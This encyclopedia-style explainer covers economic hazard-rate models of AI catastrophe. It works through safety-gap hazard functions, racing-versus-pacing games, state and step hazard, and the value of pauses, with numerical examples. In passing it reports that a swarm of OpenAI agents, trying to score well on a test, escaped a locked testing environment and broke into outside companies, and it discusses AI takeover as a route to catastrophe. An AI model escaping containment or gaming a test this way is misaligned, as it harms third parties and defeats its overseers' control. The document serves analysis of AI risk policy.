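# Hazard-rate models of AI catastrophe in which risk rises with the gap between capability and safety

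## Hazard rates and the idea of a safety gap

Hazard-rate models of AI catastrophe are mathematical models in which a disaster can happen at any moment and becomes more likely as the most capable AI system moves further ahead of what safety work can handle. Economists use them to work out when competing AI companies will race, when they will hold back voluntarily, and how much a pause would be worth. The central example is *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI and both face the same risk of catastrophe.

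Definitions of "catastrophe" vary slightly between authors, but the hazard is calculated the same way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Fudenberg and Koh's model requires only an event that permanently ends both firms' profits.

### Rates, survival and cumulative hazard

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. This condition is why the hazard rate for death is extremely high at age 105, even though very few people die at that age. Very few people live to 105, but those who do are in great danger of dying within the year.

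Suppose the hazard stays at 1 percent a month for a year. Adding up the twelve months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The survival probability, which is the chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe, is e^−0.12, or about 0.887, so the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because adding the monthly hazards counts December's risk even in cases where the catastrophe already happened in March.

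A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H) that a catastrophe occurs. When the hazard rate changes over time, H is the area under its curve. The probability is close to H when H is small, but well below it when H has built up over a long period. For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for ten years adds up to an H of 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the formula converts it to 70 percent.

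A probability P can also be converted back into a cumulative hazard, which is −ln(1 − P), where ln is the natural logarithm. Gan applies this to a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judges the chance of catastrophe to be 75 percent if companies develop the most powerful systems at full speed. The survival probability is then 25 percent, so the cumulative hazard is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39.

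Working with hazards makes some comparisons easier and helps avoid the common mistake of assuming that halving the hazard halves the probability of catastrophe. If a safety measure halves the hazard at every moment, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 falls to 0.69, and the probability falls from 75 percent to 50 percent, rather than to 37.5 percent. The error is small when the probability is low. In the 1-percent-a-month case, halving the hazard lowers the probability from 11 percent to just under 6 percent.

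### Why a rate and not a single gamble

A simpler model would treat the arrival of powerful AI as a single event with some probability of disaster. In the popular version of this model, that probability is fixed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects this idea of "grim cosmic dice" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good objection to a fixed probability, but not to the single-event model itself, which could assign a lower probability of disaster when developers are careful.

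A stronger reason for using a rate is that the danger has no single date. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), lists several routes to catastrophe: AI systems with the wrong goals might take over, people might misuse systems that work as intended, and a state might start a war to stop its enemy from building AGI first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The paper stresses that these risks are "not one-shot" and could materialise at different stages, including long after the first AGI exists.

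A hazard-rate model, unlike one that treats catastrophe as a single chance event, can show how the pace of development affects risk. Consider two invented paths to the same level of capability. The fast one lasts 12 months at an average hazard of 4 percent a month, for a cumulative hazard of 0.48 and a 38 percent chance of catastrophe. The slow one lasts 24 months, but the hazard averages only 1 percent a month because safety work has more time to keep up. Its cumulative hazard is 0.24, and the chance of catastrophe is 21 percent. If the extra time does nothing for safety and the hazard stays at 4 percent, the slow path's cumulative hazard rises to 0.96 and the chance of catastrophe to 62 percent, far worse than on the fast path. A slowdown can therefore cut the risk or raise it, depending on what drives the hazard.

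The hazard rate also affects how a firm values future profits. A firm discounts money that arrives later, and it should discount it again for the chance that a catastrophe comes first. If the hazard is constant, the two rates add, so a firm that discounts at 5 percent a year and faces a hazard of 12 percent a year values the future as if it discounted at 17 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a firm that cares only about profit takes the danger into account this way, because a catastrophe would wipe out its future profits.

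Assuming a known hazard function is convenient, but it leaves out learning. If everyone knows the hazard rate, they learn nothing about it from surviving another month. Much of the worry about AI, however, concerns facts that are already settled but hidden, such as whether a given system has goals its developers did not intend. A year without catastrophe should count as some evidence about those facts. Economists have built models in which society learns about a technology's harms as it adopts it, and Gan cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and Gans (2025) as examples.

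### Forerunners in environmental economics

Gan traces hazard-rate models to economists who studied environmental collapse, naming Cropper (1976), Clarke and Reed (1994) and Tsur and Zemel (1996). In their models, the probability of a catastrophe depends on a stock that a planner controls, such as pollution. Each year's emissions add to what is already in the air or water, natural processes remove some of it, and the chance of collapse depends on the total.

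Because the danger depends on the stock of pollution, a country that stops emitting today still faces the danger from its past emissions. Similarly, when the AI firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop developing, the systems they have already built continue to generate risk until safety work catches up.

The AI models differ from the earlier ones in two ways. Gan adds a second stock, the accumulated knowledge from safety research, which scales down the hazard. A company must build that knowledge with computing power it could have used to advance its products. Fudenberg and Koh replace the planner with two rivals, so neither controls the stock alone.

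### The safety gap in words

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the counterpart of the pollution stock is the safety gap, D = A − X. The capability frontier, A, is the capability of the most advanced developer. The safety threshold, X, is the highest capability that current safety work can handle without catastrophic risk. The safety gap is distinct from the lead, which is the distance between one company and another.

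"Safety work" here is broad. Fudenberg and Koh mention both alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and the preparedness of institutions. X could therefore rise because of a laboratory breakthrough or because a government had learned to respond quickly to an incident.

Suppose a company developing at full speed gains one unit of capability a month, while the safety threshold rises by half a unit a month. If both start at zero, ten months at full speed bring capability to 10 and the threshold to 5, leaving a gap of 5. If the company then stops completely, the threshold takes another ten months to catch up. Each month at full speed therefore takes a month's pause to undo, and the company faces catastrophic risk during both periods. Had it developed at half speed from the start, it would have stayed at the threshold and faced no catastrophic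 risk.

Amodei made the same point without symbols in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Earlier that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside companies' computers while trying to score well on a test, causing minor damage. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. This is a claim about D, because the danger grows as capability rises while safety stays fixed.

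The weakness of this picture is its assumption that the threshold rises at a steady rate whatever the companies do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but present the case against this assumption fairly. Researchers may need powerful systems to study, since results from weak ones often fail to carry over, and powerful systems may do much of the safety research. If so, slowing A also slows X, and the time gained is worth less than it appears.

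Amodei partly agrees. He argues in the September essay that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too primitive to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. But he thinks an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the threshold moves faster when there is something worth studying, rather than at the constant speed Fudenberg and Koh assume to make the game solvable. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

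### The pacing debate of 2026

The mathematics had been available for decades, but the new models came in response to a fast-growing public argument about whether AI companies should slow down.

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and for a government power to block dangerous releases, but it did not yet call for a general limit on the speed of development. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to harden itself.

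The same month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories by the end of July; Fudenberg and Koh cite a later version with 1,386. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Some signed even this modest request with doubts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

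By September the requests went further. State lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the companies to pace the frontier together in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. The plan does not call for a halt, which Amodei's November sequel describes as infeasible and undesirable. The economists also distinguish pacing from stopping. They define *racing* as developing at full speed, *pacing* as developing as fast as safety advances, and *pausing* as not developing at all.

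Some critics suspected a commercial motive. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a conversation on open-source AI, the investor Ben Horowitz discussed the danger of a few laboratories controlling the market. Dayen (2026) argued in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* that slowing down is in the leading developers' financial interest anyway.

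Fudenberg and Koh's model is poorly suited to assessing these complaints. It has two firms and no newcomers, so the incumbents have nobody to shut out. Development costs nothing, so no firm would slow down to save money. If Dayen is right about the companies' finances, restraint should be easier to obtain than the model implies, though the firms would deserve less credit for it.

The other main criticism is that slowing down gives a rival the lead. Fudenberg and Koh find versions of this argument in Andreessen (2023), Aschenbrenner (2024) and Cowen (2026), and the rival is often China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote a 2024 report in which a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Whether a rival would press ahead depends on what it stands to lose. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe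 pace without a government forcing them to.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

In economics, a game is a situation in which several parties make choices and each party's result depends on what the others choose. Economists describe a game by listing the players, the choices open to them, and what each player receives from every combination of choices.

A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation that could arise, including those that never do. For example, one strategy is to develop at the speed of safety for as long as the rival does, and to race forever if the rival speeds up.

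An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It may not be good for any of them, and a game can have more than one equilibrium.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma to describe the racing view. The middle column of the table below gives their payoffs for two developers, A and B. The right-hand column adds the assumption that if either developer races, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

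| Choices | Payoffs to A and B, no catastrophe | Payoffs to A and B, 50 percent risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| B races, A holds back | 0 and 4 | 0 and 2 |
| Both race | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

Without the danger, a developer gets more from racing whatever its rival does, 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would be better off holding back. With the danger, a developer whose rival holds back gets 3 from holding back and only 2 from racing, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, since a developer who stops while the other continues gets nothing. With these payoffs, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the risk reaches 25 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum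 warn against reading much into their numbers beyond the order in which they rank the outcomes, and the same caution applies to the 25 percent threshold.

They also concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but reply that one can influence the opponent's choice. Neither side can do that in a table like this one, because both choose once and at the same time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time, so each can respond to the other. The danger they weigh is a hazard rate that depends on the gap they have opened between capability and safety.

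## How the safety gap sets the hazard

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the running total of those speeds. The safety gap is D = A − X, where the frontier A is the higher of the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold X rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The threshold therefore always rises, but more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed.

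If the leading firm develops at speed a, the gap changes at the rate a − g. It widens by 1 − g per month while the leader races, holds steady while the leader paces at speed g, and narrows by g per month while the leader pauses.

The hazard rate, written λ, depends on the gap alone:

- λ(D) = 0 if D is zero or less
- λ(D) = λ0 + φ(D) if D is above zero

Here λ0 is a fixed amount that applies as soon as the frontier passes the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and never falls as the gap widens. Fudenberg and Koh also require φ to be concave, so each extra unit of gap adds no more to the hazard than the one before. A straight line meets this condition, and so does a curve that flattens out.

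A positive λ0 makes the hazard jump at the threshold. If λ0 is 0.05 a month, a firm at the threshold faces no risk, while a firm just above it faces about 5 percent a month. Such a jump would make sense if the danger came from one ability, such as escaping from the laboratory's computers, which a system either has or lacks. If λ0 is zero, the hazard rises gradually and a small overshoot adds very little risk.

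The formula does not include the firm's speed. A firm that has stopped at a gap of 1 faces the same hazard as one passing through that gap at full speed. The formula therefore leaves out step hazard, the risk that each advance itself creates.

### A linear example

Suppose the hazard is 0.2 times D a month, with no jump, and safety advances at a speed of 0.5. A firm starts at the threshold, races until the gap reaches 1, and then pauses until safety catches up.

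The gap widens by half a unit a month, so the race lasts two months. During that time the hazard climbs from 0 to 0.2, averaging 0.1, so the race adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard. The pause also lasts two months at the same average hazard and adds another 0.2. The total of 0.4 gives a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster safety work.

| Safety speed g | Racing to a gap of 1 | Pausing until safety catches up | Total cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
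|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 months, adds 0.125 | 5 months, adds 0.5 | 0.625 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2 months, adds 0.2 | 2 months, adds 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 5 months, adds 0.5 | 1.25 months, adds 0.125 | 0.625 | 46% |

When safety progresses slowly, most of the risk comes during the pause, because the firm opens the gap in about five weeks and then waits five months for safety to catch up.

The general total follows the same steps. If the hazard is κD, where κ is the slope, racing to a gap of D takes D/(1 − g) months and the pause takes D/g months. The average hazard in both phases is κD/2. The cumulative hazard is therefore

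κD/2 × [D/(1 − g) + D/g] = κD²/(2g(1 − g)).

The pause accounts for a share of 1 − g of this total, which is 80 percent when g is 0.2.

The risk is as high with fast safety work as with slow because the table holds the gap fixed, and a firm must race for five months to open that gap when safety work is fast. If the firm races for two months in every case, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent at a safety speed of 0.2, 33 percent at 0.5 and 10 percent at 0.8.

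Because the formula squares the gap, one long race is riskier than several short ones. At a safety speed of 0.5, the firm in the example reaches a capability of 2 after four months. It could get there in the same time with two one-month races, each followed by a one-month pause. The gap would never exceed 0.5, and the risk would fall from 33 percent to 18 percent. Pacing would get it there with no risk, so the only benefit of racing is higher capability, and therefore higher profit, in the meantime.

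The case for short races is weaker if the hazard rate jumps when capability crosses the safety threshold. A jump of λ0 = 0.05 per month adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard of both racing patterns, because the firm spends four months above the threshold in each.

### Concave and exponential hazards

Gan builds the hazard by multiplication. He starts with the danger a model would pose without any safety research and multiplies it by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to S halves the hazard. A simplified version of this is

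λ = h0·e^(cF − S),

where F is capability, h0 is the hazard at the start and c measures how steeply danger rises with capability. Taking logarithms gives ln λ = ln h0 + cF − S. The logarithm of the hazard is therefore a straight line in a gap, cF − S, between capability and safety. The hazard itself is convex, so each unit of gap adds more than the unit before it, and it never reaches zero.

The next table compares three invented hazard functions that agree at a gap of 1.

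| Gap D | Concave, 0.2√D | Linear, 0.2D | Exponential, 0.05 × 4^D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

For the race to a gap of 1 and back at a safety speed of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 41 percent with the concave function, 33 percent with the linear one and 35 percent with the exponential one. The choice of function matters little for a short trip above the threshold, but a great deal when firms stay at the threshold or go far beyond it.

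Staying at the threshold is safe under the first two functions. Under the exponential one, a firm that paces at a gap of zero faces a hazard of 0.05 a month, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. Pacing then only keeps the hazard from growing, and to reduce it the firm has to advance capability more slowly than safety improves.

The choice of function also affects whether firms that have gone too far should pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two tied firms that are far enough above the threshold do better by racing than by waiting for safety. When the hazard is very high, a firm's expected remaining life is roughly 1 divided by the hazard. One more unit of capability raises its profits by a fixed percentage but shortens its expected life. With a linear hazard, going from a gap of 1 to 2 doubles the hazard, but going from 20 to 21 raises it by only 5 percent, so the extra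 profit eventually outweighs the lost time. With the exponential function, every unit quadruples the hazard, so firms should still pause however far above the threshold they are, unless a unit of capability also quadruples profits.

Concavity also supports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If the safety speed rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the extra speed a firm gains by racing instead of pacing falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25, and so does the gap after any number of months of racing. The danger at each date then falls by at most half if the hazard is concave, but by three quarters if the hazard is proportional to the square of the gap. In the second case, the danger of racing can fall by more than the reward, so better safety work could encourage firms to race.

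A higher hazard at every gap makes racing less attractive, whatever the shape of the hazard curve. But Fudenberg and Koh's results on threats of future racing and on hidden progress require the hazard to have an upper limit, which rules out both the linear and exponential functions.

Nobody has data that could determine the shape of the curve relating the hazard to the safety gap. In Gan's main scenario, the hazard at full speed rises about 250-fold in 18 months, from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, but he chose the functions to produce a steep rise. A realistic curve might be convex at first, as systems gain the abilities they need to cause a catastrophe, and flatten out once they have all of those abilities. Gan's form would then suit small gaps and Fudenberg and Koh's would suit large ones.

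### One scale and a safe region

Subtracting X from A makes sense only if capability and safety are measured on the same scale. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, had already described a similar idea without equations. In his version, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it can build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range.

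Carlsmith concedes that capability has many dimensions. A company might have good safeguards against a model that writes malicious code and none against a model that manipulates its users. He replies that the picture still applies, since the aim is still to avoid unsafe regions. That is enough to decide whether a developer is safe, but it is less help with a hazard function, which depends on how far into the unsafe region the developer has gone. There is no obvious way to compare a small failing in one dimension with a large one in another.

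A better defence is to define the threshold in units of capability. We can fix an acceptable chance of failure, as Carlsmith suggests, and let X be the capability of the most powerful system that meets this standard. Capability and the threshold then share a scale by definition. However, Fudenberg and Koh's hazard is exactly zero at the threshold, while an acceptable chance of failure is rarely zero.

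Some economists reject the idea of a risk-free region. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that the hazard is positive at every level of technology, so a society that stops developing is still certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. Even a hazard of 0.1 percent a month adds up to a 70 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. If a shock returned the world to its condition in 1924, they argue, the hazard might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise the growing literature in which stagnation is "perfectly safe".

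This criticism is less of a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's assumption than it might seem. A background hazard that doesn't depend on what the firms do works like a higher discount rate, so they can set that hazard to zero and raise the discount rate instead.

This no longer works if AI could reduce the background risk, for example by speeding up vaccine development. Pausing would then delay that reduction, which the gap does not measure. How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. In Gan's scenario the hazard is never zero, yet a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first systems are not very dangerous and safety research continues. A very low hazard adds little risk over a year or two, but much more over a century.

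### The level of capability and the firm behind

In the gap model, a system with capability 101 and threshold 100 is exactly as dangerous as one with capability 1 and threshold 0. Many people would expect the more powerful system to be worse, since it could do more harm after the same small failure of control.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard depends on the level of technology. It is proportional to A^α·x^β, where A is now the general level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society does not give up for safety. If α is 1 and β is 2, each doubling of technology doubles the hazard, and society must cut x by about 29 percent to offset this. Society must therefore give up a growing share of possible consumption to keep the risk constant. According to an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, spending a fixed share of output on safety holds risk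 constant only in the "knife-edge" case where risk has no tendency to rise with the size of the economy.

One can still express this hazard in terms of a gap. Its logarithm is a constant plus α·ln A + β·ln x, which is again a balance between technology and safety, measured on different scales. In general, one can rescale capability so that equal gaps carry equal danger. But if powerful systems need more safety work per unit of capability, the threshold rises more slowly on the new scale as systems improve. The assumption that only the gap matters is therefore easy to defend on its own but much harder to combine with a constant safety speed. Fudenberg and Koh need both assumptions because, together with their profit function, they make a race from the threshold look the same at every level of capability, apart from the scale of profits.

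In the same formula, A is the higher of the two firms' capabilities, so the follower's systems add nothing to the hazard, even if they are also far above the threshold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead lets a catastrophe start at any laboratory. In the linear example, a leader with a gap of 1 and a follower with a gap of 0.9 would produce a hazard of 0.2 a month under Fudenberg and Koh's rule. If the two firms' hazards are added together, the total is 0.38 a month, and the chance of catastrophe within a month at those gaps rises from 18 to 32 percent.

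Counting only the leader's risk is reasonable when both firms use the same safety methods and those methods fail for the same reasons. If the leader's system has already reached a given capability level without escaping control, a similar system built later, with better safety knowledge, should be less of a worry. But Carlsmith notes that developers can have different safety ranges, so a careless follower could be in danger at a level that a careful leader handles well. The assumption also affects what counts as good behaviour. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races to catch up while the leader waits, which adds no risk only because the follower is assumed to create none.

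### A fixed speed for safety

One objection to treating the speed g as constant is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the models at each level of capability before the next ones replace them. They should therefore learn less at each level, even if they learn more per month. Carlsmith similarly argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI systems do most of the safety research, it still matters how much time they have.

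These arguments show that time helps, but not that safety advances at the same speed whatever developers do. In Gan's model, the speed depends on how a laboratory uses its computing power. He assumes that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because a laboratory learns from models it has already released. If a laboratory pauses and uses all its research computing power for safety, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, safety knowledge grows half as fast as usual.

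Applying these multiples to the linear example makes the chance of catastrophe depend on why a firm pauses. After racing to a gap of 1 at a usual safety speed of 0.5, a firm that pauses to do safety research closes the gap in about four weeks, and the total chance of catastrophe is 25 percent. A firm that pauses to serve customers needs four months, and the chance is 45 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives 33 percent in both cases because it represents a pause only as a speed of zero.

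The assumption of a constant speed fits institutions better than laboratories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislation and public deliberation take time and that nobody can speed them up at will. The part of the threshold that reflects institutional preparedness may well move at its own pace. The assumption gets worse the more safety depends on technical research inside the competing companies. Modelling safety research that improves as AI models do is a separate problem.

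### A known hazard and near misses

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, both firms know the hazard function. Suppose instead that they think the slope κ is equally likely to be 0.02 (the mild case) or 0.38 (the severe case), for an average of 0.2. If safety advances at a speed of 0.5, racing to a gap of 1 and then pausing until safety catches up carries a 4 percent risk of catastrophe in the mild case and a 53 percent risk in the severe case. The average is 29 percent, compared with 33 percent for a known slope of 0.2. If the firms survive, they should raise the probability of the mild case from 50 to 67 percent. This lowers their estimate of the slope from 0.2 to about 0.14, so the same gap looks less dangerous to them even though the technology has not changed.

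For a single short race, then, using the average slope gives roughly the right risk. It is less accurate about how firms behave, because firms that expect to learn about the danger will act differently from the start. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Koh and Sanguanmoo, models a developer that learns about a technology's dangers both by advancing it and by waiting. Going slowly today is valuable partly because it preserves the option to stop later if the developer learns that the dangers are serious. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and building them has taught researchers a great deal.

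They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include near misses like this. Firms in the model can respond only to a public history of their capabilities, the safety threshold and whether the catastrophe has happened, so they can't respond to an escape. In reality, the escape helped to change what the heads of AI companies said about slowing down.

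The simplest remedy is to solve the game again after each incident with a new hazard function. An incident that persuades both firms that the hazard is higher at every gap would make pacing easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh's comparison of high and low hazards implies. But this approach treats each incident as a complete surprise. Firms that expect warnings before a catastrophe might race further than the model predicts, trusting that they will have time to stop. They have an extra reason to hold back if they expect useful evidence to arrive even while they wait.

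## Risk from holding a capability and risk from advancing it

State hazard accrues for every month spent at a given capability level, while step hazard accrues for every unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. A company that keeps a dangerous model in use faces state hazard, because each month the model could act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model creates step hazard, because nobody knows the model's properties until it exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model all of the danger is state hazard, because it depends only on the safety gap. Gan includes both kinds in his models and credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

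A pause immediately ends the risk from advancing a capability (step hazard), but the risk from holding one (state hazard) continues until safety work reduces it. How much a slowdown helps therefore depends on which hazard is larger.

### A tripwire at an unknown level

The simplest way to get step hazard is to assume that a catastrophe happens as soon as the capability frontier crosses a tripwire at some unknown level. Let Q(F) be the probability that the tripwire lies at or below capability F, and let q(F) be its density, the probability per unit of capability.

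If developers have reached F safely, the tripwire must lie higher up. The chance of hitting it in the next small stretch, per unit of capability, is then

k(F) = q(F) / (1 − Q(F)).

A developer advancing at a speed of v units a month faces a hazard rate of k(F)·v a month, so the hazard is zero if the developer stops.

Suppose the tripwire is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Advancing from 0 to 1 carries a 10 percent risk, whether it takes a month or a year. For a developer who has reached 5 safely, advancing to 6 carries a 20 percent risk, because the tripwire must lie somewhere in the remaining five units.

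If the tripwire is fixed, advancing slowly only postpones the catastrophe. Developers can avoid it only if they stop before reaching the tripwire or safety researchers find a way to disarm it.

Once the leader has safely passed a level, everyone knows that the tripwire isn't there. If a rival faces the same tripwire, it adds no risk by reaching that level later. Fudenberg and Koh's rule of counting only the leader's capability therefore suits a shared tripwire better than state hazard, where every dangerous system in use could cause a catastrophe.

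### Adding up risk by capability level

Gan's hazard rate combines the two kinds:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·v]·e^(−S)

h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability, and S is safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

To see what speed does, leave out safety knowledge for a moment. Crossing a small stretch of capability dF takes dF/v months. The stretch therefore adds h(F)/v·dF of state hazard and k(F)·dF of step hazard. Adding up all the stretches gives the cumulative hazard:

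H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Halving the speed doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If safety researchers learn nothing in the extra time, slowing down can only increase the risk. In Gan's scenario, a rule that stretches development from 18 months to 30 raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

Safety knowledge changes this because a slower developer reaches each level later, when researchers know more. In Gan's companion paper on racing laboratories, each level's contribution to the sum shrinks by a factor that depends on when the developer reaches that level. The table below shows an invented case with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.5. In the last column, safety knowledge starts at zero and grows by 0.05 a month, so each month of research removes about 5 percent of all later hazard.

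| Time to cross the range | State hazard, no learning | Step hazard, no learning | Chance of catastrophe, no learning | Chance of catastrophe, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.1 | 0.5 | 45% | 38% |
| 20 months | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 36% |
| 40 months | 0.4 | 0.5 | 59% | 32% |

The slow path is safer only if safety knowledge grows fast enough to make up for the extra time spent with dangerous systems. If the state hazard is 0.02 a month, the total step hazard is 0.3, and the rate of learning is the same, the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent on a path that takes 10 months and 38 percent on one that takes 40.

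### When a month's pause lowers the risk

Suppose a developer pauses for a month and then resumes the path it would otherwise have followed. If w is the monthly state hazard when the pause begins, after allowing for existing safety knowledge, the pause adds about w to the cumulative hazard.

Let m be the amount by which safety knowledge grows during the month, and R the cumulative hazard still ahead, including both state and step hazard. The new knowledge reduces all of that later hazard by a fraction of about m, which saves m·R. The pause therefore lowers the risk when

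m·R > w.

For example, suppose the hazard still ahead is 1.0, safety knowledge grows by 5 percent a month, and the current state hazard is 0.02 a month. Pausing for a month lowers the hazard ahead by about 0.05 but adds about 0.02 of state hazard. The net reduction of 0.03 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 63 percent to 62 percent. A 12-month pause lowers it to 52 percent.

Step hazard strengthens the case for pausing because it counts towards the hazard still ahead but does not add to the hazard during a pause. If half of a developer's current hazard is step hazard, a pause carries half the hazard it would if all of it were state hazard.

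In the example, a pause stops being worthwhile once the hazard still ahead falls below 0.4, because the developer would be holding a dangerous system for longer to reduce the risk from only a short stretch of further development. In Gan's 18-month scenario, this happens about two months before the end. Delaying the pause can be better if researchers learn more from stronger models. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to about month 9. With higher productivity alone, the best time is still the beginning.

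More productive safety research can also make a pause less valuable. Each month of the pause then removes a larger fraction of the future hazard, but the research done during normal development leaves less hazard to remove. In Gan's racing paper, the value of a month of delay first rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive.

The rule doesn't determine when to resume. As safety knowledge grows during the pause, the hazard ahead and the current state hazard shrink in the same proportion, so if the first month of pausing is worthwhile, the next is too, although each month reduces risk by less than the one before. Any reason to resume must be something the calculation leaves out, such as a rival catching up or the delay in AI's benefits.

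The assumption that the developer resumes its old path is also doubtful. Computing power may keep growing during the pause, so the developer can move faster afterwards and spend less time at each dangerous level. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. But this result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, catching up after a pause could add risk.

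### Growth as a way out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same accounting to argue for faster progress. They consider all of civilisation over centuries, and define catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In the simplest model of their 2024 version, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so there is no step hazard, and faster progress reduces the time spent exposed to the hazard at each level.

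If the hazard does not fall towards zero quickly enough as technology advances, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances. If the hazard does fall quickly enough, faster progress raises the chance of survival, even if the hazard rises in the short run, because the safe period arrives sooner.

The simple model gives no reason to expect a safe period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one because rich societies care more about safety. They add a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up to reduce the hazard, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. Their hazard formula is A^α·x^β, where x is the share of possible consumption that remains after the planner's choice.

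While society is poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, they value an extra unit of consumption less and staying alive more. Eventually the planner starts cutting x fast enough that the hazard falls even though technology is becoming more dangerous. This rise and fall is called an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises and later falls as a country develops.

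Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and about a third as much if γ is 1.5.

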